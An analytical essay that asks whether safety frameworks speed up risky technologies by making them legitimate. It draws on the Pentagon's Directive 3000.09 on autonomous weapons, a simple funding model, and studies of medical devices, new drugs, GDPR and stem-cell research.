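# When a safety framework speeds up a risky technology by making it legitimate

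## What it means for a safety rule to speed up a technology

Governments, research funders and companies often respond to a dangerous technology with a safety framework, a written set of procedures that a risky project must pass through. Most people expect these frameworks to slow projects down, because they add tests, paperwork and signatures, and somebody with authority can refuse to sign. Some critics argue that a framework can also speed a technology up. Once an official way of doing something exists, people who used to say "we don't do that" have a harder time saying it.

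Autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once activated, are a well-known case. In November 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, which Human Rights Watch (2013) described as the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons. Mark Gubrud, a physicist and member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), argued in ICRAC's 2013 article *US killer robot policy* that the directive overrode long-standing resistance within the military and showed vendors that the Pentagon was a serious buyer. Many readers took the directive for a cautious document, and some thought it imposed a ten-year moratorium, but a Pentagon spokesman had confirmed to Gubrud that it was "not a moratorium on anything".

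Gubrud was writing about a year after the directive came out, too early to measure its effects. Lawfare, a national security law site, later described a quite different reaction, with some leaders in the department treating the directive as a de facto barricade to developing autonomous systems. Whether the rule sped up or slowed down the development of these weapons depends on what happened inside the Pentagon and on what "speed up" means.

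### Procedures, limits and legitimacy

A procedural rule requires people to take certain steps before doing something, while a substantive limit forbids an act or product regardless of the steps taken. The law of war sets a substantive limit by forbidding any weapon that soldiers cannot direct at lawful targets and away from civilians. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is mostly procedural. When the Pentagon reissued it in 2023, the trade news site Breaking Defense reported the official explanation that the directive set requirements rather than prohibiting any particular weapon system.

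Real rules don't always fit neatly into these categories. A procedural rule works as a ban if the officials who must approve a weapon always refuse. Design requirements are also hard to classify. A Senate committee bill described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* would require autonomous weapons to have fail-safe mechanisms and some way for a human to intervene or shut them down. This would forbid weapons without those features and allow any weapon that has them.

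A limit can also be too vague to restrict much. The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the phrase has no agreed definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), the US Mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the circumstances.

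Gubrud's claim rests on a process that sociologists call legitimation, in which people who could block, fund or work on an activity come to see it as acceptable. Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995) gives the usual definition of legitimacy as "a generalized perception or assumption" that what an entity does is "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the standards of some "socially constructed system of norms, values, beliefs, and definitions". In Suchman's account, pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, moral legitimacy on its moral approval, and cognitive legitimacy on the activity being easy to understand and take for granted. A safety framework could plausibly supply any of the three. A vendor might see a future customer, a worried officer might see that someone has dealt with the ethics, and an administrator might see a familiar approval process.

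Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016), in *Organizational Legitimacy*, recount that Suchman later recommended dropping the word "desirable" from his definition of legitimacy. That matters here because a weapon or a virus experiment can go ahead without anyone liking it, as long as people regard it as appropriate. Deephouse and colleagues also replace the split between legitimate and illegitimate with four states: illegitimate, debated, proper (recently examined and passed) and accepted (nobody thinks to question it). A safety review is one way of vouching for an organisation, and they say people often accept an organisation because an influential body, such as a state agency, has already vouched for it.

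Legitimacy matters to Deephouse and colleagues because most people and firms will only do business with organisations they consider legitimate. One of their examples is a safety rule. British Columbia decided to give timber access only to contractors who could demonstrate acceptable safety standards, including among their subcontractors, so meeting the standard gave a contractor access to the market. All this research concerns organisations, and Deephouse and colleagues say only that many of their refinements may apply to other subjects. Extending the idea to a whole technology is a reasonable guess that still needs evidence.

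Acceleration means that development comes sooner, or on a larger scale, than it would have without the framework. Fast growth after a rule appears doesn't count if growth would have been just as fast without it. A framework can also speed up one stage of development and slow another. For example, it might bring research money forward by two years, then delay fielding by three while engineers run the extra tests.

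### Faster than what?

The phrase "without the framework" is the difficult part of that definition because it requires a baseline, the situation that would otherwise have existed. The four main candidates are no rule, an informal taboo, a moratorium, and a stricter law such as a ban.

Suppose a firm wants to run crewless tugboats in a harbour and needs one year to get them ready. The harbour authority writes a safety rule that requires trials and an inspection, so the first tug sails after two years. The table compares that date with what might have happened without the rule.

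| Baseline | First tug sails without the rule | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No rule: the firm launches when ready | after 1 year | 1 year slower |
| Informal taboo: harbour pilots and insurers refuse to deal with crewless boats until year five | after 5 years | 3 years faster |
| Moratorium: a three-year halt, then a year's preparation | after 4 years | 2 years faster |
| Ban: repealed after nine years, then a year's preparation | after 10 years | 8 years faster |

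The text of the rule is the same in every row. An engineer at the firm, who compares it with launching next spring, will see it as a delay, while a harbour pilot who had been refusing to work near the technology will see it as a reason to go ahead. Both are right, because they are comparing the rule with different alternatives.

Even with "no rule", a new technology is subject to whatever general safety, health and environmental law a country already has, as the essay *Does Regulating Emerging Technologies Promote Innovation?* points out. The tugs would still have to obey the rules on collisions at sea, and weapons have to go through a legal review whether or not they are autonomous.

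Nobody gets to observe the baseline, so in practice people are guessing between several. Suppose that without the safety rule there was a probability *p* of the ban, and otherwise no rule at all. The expected wait for the first tug is then (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 10, or 1 + 9*p* years. The safety rule gives a wait of two years. The two are equal when *p* is one in nine. If the ban was any likelier than that, the rule speeds up tugboats on average, even though it probably delayed them. At *p* = 0.3 the expected wait without the rule is 3.7 years, yet seven times out of ten the firm would have sailed a year earlier without it. (This assumes the rule kills off the ban entirely. If a ban could still follow, the gain shrinks.)

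Much of the disagreement about Directive 3000.09 is about what would have happened without it. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published a call for a pre-emptive ban two days before the Pentagon issued the directive. Anyone who thinks such a ban was within reach should count the directive as a big acceleration. Anyone who thinks it was never going to happen should compare the directive with the military's existing reluctance, or with no policy at all. In a separate statement, Human Rights Watch (2013) itself treated the policy as a restraint worth keeping, and warned that without global rules the US "may not stick with its policy". The Pentagon's working group had started on the policy in the spring of 2011, so the two-day gap is not evidence that the Pentagon was trying to head off a ban.

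### Intention, effect and harm

People who say that a safety rule "greased the wheels" are usually claiming that its authors meant it to speed up development, that it did, and that this was bad. Each claim needs its own evidence, and any one can be true without the others.

The Federation of American Scientists reported when the 2012 directive came out that its declared aim was to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks nobody meant to make. The 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, kept the aim of minimising failures. Neither stated aim is about speeding up the technology, though official statements of purpose are weak evidence of intention, since drafters can have reasons they don't write down.

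By 2026 the US government was explicit about wanting speed. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, President Trump promised to "responsibly accelerate" the use of AI in intelligence and warfare, and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 in line with that policy. He also complained that earlier administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy" that hampered the adoption of AI. The memorandum shows that the government intended to speed up adoption by rewriting a rule, but not that adoption actually sped up.

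A safety rule can also speed up a technology without anyone intending it. A committee that cares only about preventing accidents may write a procedure so reassuring that the last objectors give in. But a framework can make stopping respectable too. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, counts regulation among the possible frictions on progress. It also describes company safety policies that treat deliberate slowdowns as legitimate when the safety evidence is insufficient. An employee who wants to delay a launch is in a stronger position if the company has already written down when it should wait. The report adds that governance is "not purely a brake", because it can also steer. A rule might change which systems people build without changing the overall pace.

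A safety rule can make each weapon safer and still increase total harm. Suppose a review process halves the chance that any given weapon attacks the wrong target, and the military, now more confident, buys three times as many. The expected number of wrong attacks rises by half (3 × 0.5 = 1.5).

Whether that is a bad trade depends on what the weapons do when they work properly, which accident rates don't measure. The White House argues that AI can enable precise operations that reduce harm to civilians. If so, fielding more weapons sooner could save lives. Human Rights Watch argues that fully autonomous weapons would be unlikely to meet key provisions of international humanitarian law on most modern battlefields, and that it would be unclear who was legally responsible for what they did. A review that reduces malfunctions doesn't resolve who is responsible. It may even weaken the campaign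 against the weapons by removing the argument about malfunctions, which had persuaded people with no objection in principle.

### Five questions to ask of a case

Since nobody can rerun history without the rule, the evidence for acceleration is always indirect. Five questions help to sort it.

A safety rule can speed up a technology by overcoming objections only if people objected before the rule existed. It also matters who objected. Public dislike of a technology may not delay it at all, but one reluctant lawyer can stop a project that needs the lawyer's signature.

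Reading a safety rule is enough to tell whether it permits what opponents wanted stopped. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does. Campaigners wanted a ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wrote guidelines for developing and using them. But permission can go unused for years, and probably will if the approval process is burdensome enough.

The closest thing to direct evidence that a rule legitimized a technology is a document in which someone cites the rule as permission, such as a budget request, a sales pitch or a memo to a doubtful commander. The absence of such documents is weaker evidence against legitimation, because people who feel reassured rarely write it down. Evidence that the rule discouraged people must also count. In Lawfare's account, Pentagon leaders saw the directive as a reason not to build.

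The case that a safety rule sped up a technology is weak if no money or projects followed the rule. Even if they did, the rule may have had little to do with them. The Naval Research Laboratory opened a new facility for developing and testing autonomous systems, with a simulated rainforest and desert, in March 2012, eight months before the directive. Anyone who credits the directive with later spending has to show a change from a trend that was already rising.

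The closest thing to a real test of whether a safety rule sped up a technology is whether comparable places without the rule moved more slowly. The book chapter *Legal Regulation of Technology* (2019) notes that different legal systems may restrict, permit or actively assist the same technology, so there is variation to study, but comparable places are hard to find. Russia deployed what Ukrainian intelligence called an autonomous loitering munition, a drone that searches for its own target, in February 2025. It was then three years into a full-scale war, which explains its haste much better than its rules do. Israel's Harpy drone, which finds and destroys enemy radars, dates from the early 1990s, some twenty years before any country had announced a policy on autonomous weapons. Just Security considers it arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's own definition. Autonomous weapons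 didn't need a safety framework to exist, so if the Pentagon's directive accelerated anything, it was their adoption by a military that had been reluctant to have them.

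## How a safety rule changes the decision to fund a risky project

A small model of the funding decision helps show when a safety rule makes a reluctant military more likely to buy an autonomous weapon, or a firm more likely to build a crewless tug. All the numbers in the worked examples are invented.

Suppose a sponsor, which could be a company, an investor or a government department, funds a project whenever

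*pV* − *C* − *K* > 0

Here *V* is what the project is worth to the sponsor if it goes ahead, *C* is the cost of developing it, and *K* is the cost of complying with the safety rule (tests, paperwork, staff time). The probability *p* is the chance that the authorities allow the project and that the people it depends on, such as engineers, suppliers, insurers and customers, also accept it. The sponsor pays *C* and *K* whatever happens, but collects *V* only if both conditions are met.

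### When the rule pays for itself

Call the chance of acceptance *p*₀ without the rule and *p*₁ with it. The project is worth *p*₀*V* − *C* without the rule and *p*₁*V* − *C* − *K* with it. Subtract one from the other and the development cost drops out. The rule makes the project more attractive if

(*p*₁ − *p*₀)*V* > *K*

In words, the increase in the chance of acceptance, multiplied by the value of acceptance, has to exceed the cost of compliance. The table applies this condition to a disputed technology and to one that most people already accept, with *V* = 100, *C* = 30 and *K* = 10.

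| Project | *p* | *pV* | Costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed, no rule | 0.25 | 25 | 30 | −5 |
| Disputed, with the rule | 0.6 | 60 | 40 | +20 |
| Accepted, no rule | 0.9 | 90 | 30 | +60 |
| Accepted, with a rule that makes acceptance certain | 1.0 | 100 | 40 | +60 |

The sponsor of the disputed project goes ahead only if there is a rule. The sponsor of the accepted project can't gain from the rule, because *p* can't go above 1, and would be worse off if the rule left any doubt. More generally, a rule can only help a sponsor if *K* is less than (1 − *p*₀)*V*, so a rule is most likely to speed up the technologies that start out with the most opposition.

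A safety rule can make a project more attractive without getting it funded. If the disputed project had cost 60 to develop, the rule would have raised its net value from −35 to −10, and the sponsor would still have turned it down.

The rule also changes how many projects go ahead. A sponsor funds any project for which *V* is more than (*C* + *K*)/*p*. For the disputed technology, that threshold falls from 120 to about 67, so projects worth between 67 and 120 become worth funding. For the accepted technology, if the rule raises *p* from 0.9 to 0.95, the threshold rises from about 33 to 42, and projects worth between those amounts are no longer funded. The rule stops these small projects because a fixed compliance cost that hardly matters to a project worth 500 can make one worth 35 not worth funding.

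Legitimation affects this model mainly through *p*, which combines the decisions of different people. Suppose the 0.25 comes from a 50% chance that officials allow the project and an independent 50% chance that the engineers agree to work on it. A rule that guarantees official permission but doesn't change the engineers' willingness raises *p* only to 0.5, and the result is +10 instead of +20. If the engineers were certain to refuse, *p* would be zero with or without permission.

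### Delay and refusal

Safety reviews take time as well as money. Suppose the sponsor pays its costs now, the review delays the payoff, and the sponsor discounts future money at 10% a year (dividing by 1.1 for each year of waiting). For the disputed project, a three-year review reduces the expected payoff from 60 to about 45 in today's money, and the result from +20 to about +5. A five-year review reduces the result to about −3. The project breaks even with a review of a little over four years.

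Up to that point, the rule still speeds up the technology, because nobody would have built it otherwise. For the accepted project, even a one-year review is purely a loss, from +60 to about +51.

Real firms seem to have break-even points too. *Risk-appropriate regulations for gene-editing technologies*, a review article, cites work on genetically modified crops by Smyth, McDonald and Falck-Zepeda, which concluded that businesses suspend further investment when decisions take longer than six years. The same article cites an estimate that firms earn an average annual return of about 21% on new food ingredients when approval takes 12 to 18 months, which is within their usual target of 15 to 25%. So firms can tolerate an approval process of about a year.

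Delay hurts a firm more when its product is patented, because the patent term starts when the inventor files and a longer assessment leaves fewer years of protected sales. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* reports a 2026 economic model in which giving the highest-risk devices up to three extra years of protection would raise firms' effort to develop them for Europe by about 13%. That figure comes from a calibrated model, and nobody has tried the policy.

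A substantive limit, or hard stop, sets *p* to zero. The sum becomes −*C* − *K*, which is negative however large *V* is. This holds only if the sponsor believes the ban will last. A sponsor who expects a repeal in five years will again discount a delayed payoff, and may start preparing early.

### Why uncertainty alone can hold up a project

So far the sponsor has had to choose between funding the project and dropping it, but most sponsors can also wait. The theory of real options, which the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, compares a chance to invest to a financial option, which gives its owner the right to buy something later without having to. The option has value, which an investor gives up by spending money that can't be recovered.

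Suppose a project has *p* = 0.5, *V* = 100, *C* = 30 and no safety rule. Funding it now is worth 50 − 30 = +20, so under the simple model the sponsor should go ahead. But suppose the government will announce in a year whether it will allow the technology. A sponsor who waits spends the 30 only if the government allows it. Half the time the sponsor makes 70 and half the time nothing, which averages 35, or about 32 after a year's discount. This is more than the 20 from funding now, so the sponsor waits.

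The sponsor in this example waits only because it can't get its 30 back and will soon know more. The project was profitable all along, and nobody has become more pessimistic. Having the option to wait raises the threshold for starting the project from *p* > 0.3 to *p* > 0.825.

If the government gave its answer today, the sponsor would instead have 35, minus the cost of the procedure. The project would start a year sooner in half of the cases and never start in the rest. So a rule can speed up the projects it permits by settling the question early, even if it doesn't make permission more likely.

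This can rescue even the disputed project from the table, where *p* was 0.25. Suppose the new procedure refuses three projects out of four, exactly as many as would have failed anyway, but does so before the sponsor has spent anything on development. The sponsor pays 10 for the review, then has a one-in-four chance of making 70, which comes to 17.5 − 10 = +7.5. Without the review it was −5. A strict committee that answers quickly can be better for investment than a vague atmosphere of disapproval, especially since a taboo has no date on which anyone finds out. (The later investment by biotechnology firms in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which settled its local rules on gene-splicing early, may owe something to this.)

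Debate over a safety rule can also delay funding, because sponsors have a reason to wait for the government's decision that they wouldn't have if it had never considered a rule. Competition can weaken this effect, since a firm that waits may lose the market to one that doesn't.

Society also has an option to protect, because a technology in wide use is hard to withdraw. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study how a regulator should handle this when people learn about a technology both by scaling it up, which risks spreading something dangerous, and by waiting, which postpones the benefits. In their model, the technology is either good or bad, its scale can only go up, and the firm leans towards risk because it doesn't bear all the harm or because it collects an outsized share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned, but it can use taxes, caps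 or any mixture of them.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may have scaled up by each date. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would scale up if it ran the technology itself with only its own information, and adjusts the cap as that information improves. They prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case result across everything the firm might know and, if the regulator is also unsure of the firm's preferences, across those it might have. The proof relies on the firm being more willing than society to take risks. If such a firm still chooses to go slower than the cap, it has a reason that society would share, so the regulator can safely leave it alone below the limit.

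The second theorem is about whether the regulator will stick to its policy. If the technology has finitely many possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that has the full worst-case guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it halfway through. This matters to a sponsor, whose estimate of *p* depends on the rule still being in force when the project is finished. Bad news can freeze the cap at its current level, but the cap never goes down, because in the model nobody can undo what has already happened.

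These results concern how to restrain an eager firm, and they do not show that a cap would attract investment. The model contains no reluctant engineers or hostile public, so a rule has no objections to overcome. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

### Medical devices

The best measurements of how review affects investment come from medical devices, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps decades of records and treats some devices differently from others. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that the first company to seek approval for a new type of high-risk device spent 34% longer in review than the next company, a difference of 7.2 months. An earlier version, Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, covers approvals from 1977 to 2007 and estimates that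 the delay costs the first company roughly 8% of the revenue the device would earn over its lifetime.

Stern used heart devices to test whether the FDA is slow with pioneers because their technology is unfamiliar. The FDA sometimes gives a new product code to a modified version of something it already knows. For example, an implantable defibrillator with two electrodes got a different code from the original with one. Being first in a new code added 5 to 7 months, even when the FDA had long understood the technology. Being the first device of its general kind added no detectable further delay.

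The delay seems to come from working out what an application should contain and how to judge it. Stern looked at four occasions between 2008 and 2010 when the FDA published formal guidance for particular heart devices, such as drug-coated stents. Average review times afterwards were 2.8 to 6.6 months shorter, depending on the device. The FDA may have chosen popular devices to write guidance for, so Stern also matched each application to similar ones for devices that never got guidance. This comparison gave an estimated reduction of 6.1 months, or 41%. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the estimate rests on 64 applications for the affected devices, and companies filed only 15 of those after the guidance came out. The 2017 article says only that published guidelines "meaningfully" reduced approval times.

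In the model's terms, Stern measured delay and the part of *K* that comes from not knowing what the regulator wants. The pioneer pays to establish the procedure and its competitors then use it for less, so each firm has a reason to let another go first. Firms short of money do appear to wait. They made up 7 to 17% of pioneers and 14 to 23% of followers, depending on the definition, though the difference is statistically weak.

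People who think regulation helps innovation often appeal to this kind of result. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that investment flows towards regulated markets. Stern's evidence supports the claim about uncertainty. But every device in that study needed FDA approval both before and after the guidance, so the study compares a clear rule with an unclear one and can't show that having the rule is better than having none. Abiri also notes that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. One review of that research found that the rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and can encourage the invention of cleaner technologies, which changes what firms invent more than how fast they invent it.

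*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) examines what happens when requirements get lighter. The FDA sorts medical devices into Class III (high risk, usually requiring clinical evidence before sale), Class II (moderate risk, usually requiring proof of equivalence to an existing device) and Class I (low risk, mostly requiring just registration). A survey of 204 mainly young firms put the average cost of getting through the process at $75 million for Class III and $24 million for Class II. Rogers compared devices that the FDA moved to a lower class between 1980 and 2015 with similar devices that it left alone or moved later. Rogers excluded moves from Class III that manufacturers had petitioned for, since those firms may have asked because they already had a product in development.

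After devices moved from Class III to Class II, patent filings and FDA submissions rose by 140 to 315% relative to the comparison devices. The largest increases came from smaller firms with less experience of regulation, as the model predicts when a large fixed *K* falls. Serious accidents did not rise by a statistically significant amount.

Moving devices from Class II to Class I had a smaller effect on inventions, but the number of firms entering the market for the first time still rose by 72%. They entered even though the move removed the defence in court that FDA clearance had given firms if a patient sued, so for these products escaping the review was apparently worth more than the legal protection. Serious accidents fell, particularly at larger firms, which have more to lose in a lawsuit.

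Rogers's results are strong evidence that *K* and delay hold back development. They come from products like soft contact lenses and ventilator tubing, which doctors and patients had long accepted, so *p* was already close to 1 and a review could hardly raise it. Rogers says the estimates apply to improvements in existing technologies, not to radically new ones.

Review can also raise *V* by giving buyers a reason to trust the product. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) compared medical devices in the European Union with those in the US, where testing requirements are stricter. Testing raised the cost of entering the market and delayed entry, but sales patterns suggested that buyers learned something valuable from it. They also estimated how much testing would maximize the total benefit to buyers and sellers. US policy was statistically indistinguishable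 from that optimum, while the EU would have gained from more testing. The optimum is defined by total benefit, so a rule can reach it and still slow products down.

### New drugs and phone apps

In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that a new drug worked, not just that it was safe. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the change had sharply reduced the number of new drugs, and this became the standard example of regulation discouraging innovation. He used data from before 1962 to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law, then compared that with how many did. One objection is that other things could have reduced the number too, such as chemists running out of easy discoveries, and a single law in a single country gives no clean way to tell. Another is that some of the missing drugs would have been useless, and the law was meant to keep those off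 the market.

Rogers contrasts Peltzman with Carpenter and colleagues, who argued in 2010 that review builds demand and so encourages firms to enter. In the model, Peltzman's argument concerns *K* and delay, and Carpenter's concerns *V*. A count of new drugs can't separate these effects because it reflects only their combined result.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018, required app developers to let users see, correct and erase their personal data, among other things. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new ones fell by half. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that consumers lost about a third of the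 benefit they got from apps, before counting any gain in privacy.

The missing apps were probably not just ones that nobody would have used, because the number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40%, according to *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research. A more serious problem is that the study had no control condition. Kollnig and Binns, two Oxford computer scientists, objected in *Response* (2022) that because of this and a missing key variable, the study probably overestimated how many apps the law had removed. They thought other changes in the Play Store might explain the disappearances better. Their complaint is mainly about the apps that vanished, but without a comparison group it is also hard to attribute the fall in new apps to one law.

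Even if the true effect was half as big, its direction fits the model. An app is cheap to make and usually worth little, so a modest *K* is enough to make it unprofitable. Hardly anyone had been refusing to make or download apps because they found them unacceptable, so the law had very little opposition to remove, and developers mostly experienced it as a cost.

### Stem cells after 2001

Many people opposed research on human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any type of cell in the body, because obtaining them meant destroying an embryo. When James Thomson's laboratory in Wisconsin first isolated the cells in 1998, it used money from a company, Geron, because Congress had barred federal funding for research that destroyed embryos. In August 2000 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) published guidelines for funding work on cells that already existed, and invited proposals. The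 incoming Bush administration froze the guidelines. In August 2001 President Bush announced a compromise that let federal money pay for research on existing cell lines (colonies of cells that a laboratory keeps growing) but not on new ones. Private and state funding remained unrestricted.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, counted how many later papers, inside and outside the US, cited 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells. They did the same for 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off that scientists had also discovered in 1998 and that no government had restricted. If American stem-cell research fell behind the rest of the world while American research on RNA interference did not, the funding policy was the likely reason.

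US output was an estimated 35 to 40% lower than it would otherwise have been. The gap was about 59% in 2002 and 2003 and about 29% from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically detectable. The recovery came mostly from researchers who could get around the rule, and top universities almost fully caught up. Harvard, for instance, founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 that had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and it kept that work physically separate from federally funded research. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell only in 2001.

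When the comparison is with other kinds of stem-cell research, the American shortfall is clear only in 2002 and 2003. Furman and colleagues reasonably distrust this comparison, because scientists who gave up on human embryonic cells could easily have switched to mouse or adult cells, which would distort both sides of the comparison.

The timing of the drop in US output is some of the best evidence for the effect of uncertainty. Output had already fallen by about half in 2001. The researchers estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so a policy announced that August can't explain much of the drop. The more likely cause is the disputed election of 2000 and the months that followed, when nobody knew whether the money would come. Furman and colleagues accept that this uncertainty, rather than the policy, may have caused much of the drop.

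Whether the policy was a restriction depends on the baseline. It was more permissive than the law in force, because it gave this research its first unobstructed route to federal money, but less permissive than what scientists had come to expect in 2000. It also imposed conditions on that money from the start. In the model, the policy lowered *C* for some projects, raised *K* for laboratories that had to run two separate sets of equipment, and may have changed *p*. The citation counts reflect all of these effects combined.

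### Why none of these studies measures legitimation

A researcher looking at patents, approvals or papers can see that a project went ahead, but has to guess which term changed. In the worked example, the rule took the sponsor from −5 to +20 by raising *p* from 0.25 to 0.6. A subsidy that cut development costs from 30 to 5 would have produced the same change. The researcher couldn't tell the two cases apart, although only the first involves people dropping their objections.

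The choice of cases makes this worse. Economists study products with good data, which are usually products that already exist in large numbers and that most people have accepted. These are the cases where the model predicts that a rule will be a burden. The studies are therefore good evidence that compliance costs are real and often large, but weak evidence about how a rule affects a technology that respectable people refuse to be involved with, because projects that nobody dared to propose leave no patents or applications to count.

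The closest thing to evidence on legitimation is qualitative. *Why Learning How to Chase Butterflies Matters*, an article about companies that develop health technologies, argues that regulators give economic value to the ventures they approve, even though that isn't their job, and that investors extract that value. This fits the idea that official approval serves as an endorsement of a company. But the article concerns approval of a single firm's product. A firm with an approved heart valve gains partly because its rivals don't have one, whereas a safety framework that makes a whole field respectable also helps the rivals.

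To measure legitimation directly, a researcher would have to ask sponsors, before and after a rule appeared, how likely they thought others were to accept the project. The sponsors' costs and expected profits would also have to stay the same in between. None of these researchers had such data.

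## Overcoming resistance inside the military: the Pentagon's 2012 directive

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012. There is some record of who objected to autonomous weapons before the directive appeared, and of what officers and officials later thought it meant. That makes it a more promising source of evidence than economic studies of regulation, which can't show people dropping their objections to a technology.

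### What the directive required

The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself, even when an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage" individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. It may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank them and choose the moment to fire. The directive also counts homing missiles that lock on to a target after launch as semi-autonomous, provided the crew's tactics "maximize the probability" that the missile's sensor, when it switches on, will detect only the intended targets.

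Weapons of both kinds had to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person did not have to approve each attack. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, gives an example in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). A commander authorizes an attack on enemy aircraft in a place where radios don't work, and an operator launches a missile. The missile then looks for a target using image-recognition software, and nobody can call it back. Horowitz regards the decisions to authorize and to launch as enough human judgment. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* asked whether a single operator managing a dozen weapons would also be enough, and the directive contains no answer.

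The directive sorted weapons by how they would be used.

| Weapon and use | Example | Extra approval |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, against any target | A homing missile | None |
| Autonomous but supervised, defending a crewed vehicle or staffed base against sudden or mass attack, and not selecting people as targets | Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship | None |
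| Autonomous, using non-lethal and non-physical force against equipment | Some kinds of electronic jamming | None |
| Any other autonomous weapon | A drone that hunts for tanks by itself | Senior review, twice |

Cyber weapons, mines and unarmed drones were outside the directive altogether.

In a senior review, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's highest-ranking officer) all had to approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, they had to make sure that the design allowed for appropriate human judgment, that the weapon would stop or consult an operator if it couldn't finish an attack in the intended time, and that its safety features minimized accidental attacks and loss of control. They also needed a preliminary legal review and a plan for realistic testing.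 The six requirements for fielding covered the test results, training, controls that operators could understand and a full legal review. If the military need was urgent, the three officials could ask the deputy secretary to waive any requirement except the legal review.

Formal development starts when a project is about to enter the Pentagon's acquisition system, so researchers could build and try out a prototype before anyone had to sign off on it. Horowitz says the directive doesn't regulate research, prototyping or experimentation, but the 2012 text is less clear. It applied to the "design, development, acquisition, testing" of weapons, among other things, and it required the armed services to support only weapons that conformed to it. A cautious laboratory director could easily have concluded that the rules covered prototypes too.

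### Resistance before 2012

On 23 September 2003, the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, held a meeting about what it would take to build armed machines that could decide for themselves when to fire. In *You've just been disarmed. Have a nice day!* (2009), the Navy engineer John Canning recalled that the centre invited lawyers from the Navy and the Office of the Secretary of Defense because it expected the law to be a major problem. According to Gubrud's ICRAC article, the lawyers assumed that robots could not distinguish civilians from combatants or avoid attacks that would harm civilians excessively, and they did not think they could ever approve such weapons.

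Military lawyers can keep a weapon from being adopted or fired. Every new American weapon needs a legal review, and commanders also listen to lawyers in the field. *The Problematic Nexus*, an Air University paper on unmanned combat aircraft, opens with a remark by General Tommy Franks, the head of US Central Command: "My JAG [military lawyer] doesn't like this, so we're not going to fire." The paper recommended that, at least "for now", the military keep a "man in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack.

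Canning suggested a way round the lawyers' objection in a 2006 presentation, *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*. Canning said that existing practice required an operator for every armed machine to prevent accidental killings, which made large numbers of machines expensive and ineffective. Canning proposed to "let the machines target other machines" and "let men target men". A robot would destroy enemy weapons on its own, and a remote operator would take over if the target was a person. Canning called the switch between the two modes "dial-a-level" autonomy, and thought the scheme might overcome some of the political and legal objections.

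The presentation also quoted an Air Force lawyer who said that the law treats a combatant and the combatant's gun alike if both are military targets. So sparing people was a concession to critics rather than a legal requirement. Canning listed several precedents, including CAPTOR, a mine in service from 1979 to 2000 that detected passing submarines and fired a torpedo at them.

The directive's exemptions resemble Canning's distinction, because the autonomous weapons exempt from senior review may not select people as targets. But Canning wanted robots to seek out and destroy enemy weapons with lethal force. The directive exempted lethal force only for local defence, so his robots would have needed all three signatures even if they never targeted a person.

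Gubrud's best evidence that resistance stopped projects is a pair of Lockheed Martin weapons from the mid-2000s, one for the Air Force and one for the Army. These small missiles would have flown over an area searching for tanks, rocket launchers, radars or people, and attacked any they recognized. The military cancelled both amid what Gubrud calls "legal, ethical, and technical questions", and replaced them with weapons that had a radio link to an operator. Gubrud doesn't separate these questions, and the technical ones alone might have been enough to end both projects.

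Gubrud's article also mentions the 2009 cancellation of Future Combat Systems, an Army programme that was to include networked drones and robots. Estimates of its eventual cost reached $300 billion, which would explain the cancellation even if no one was uneasy about robots.

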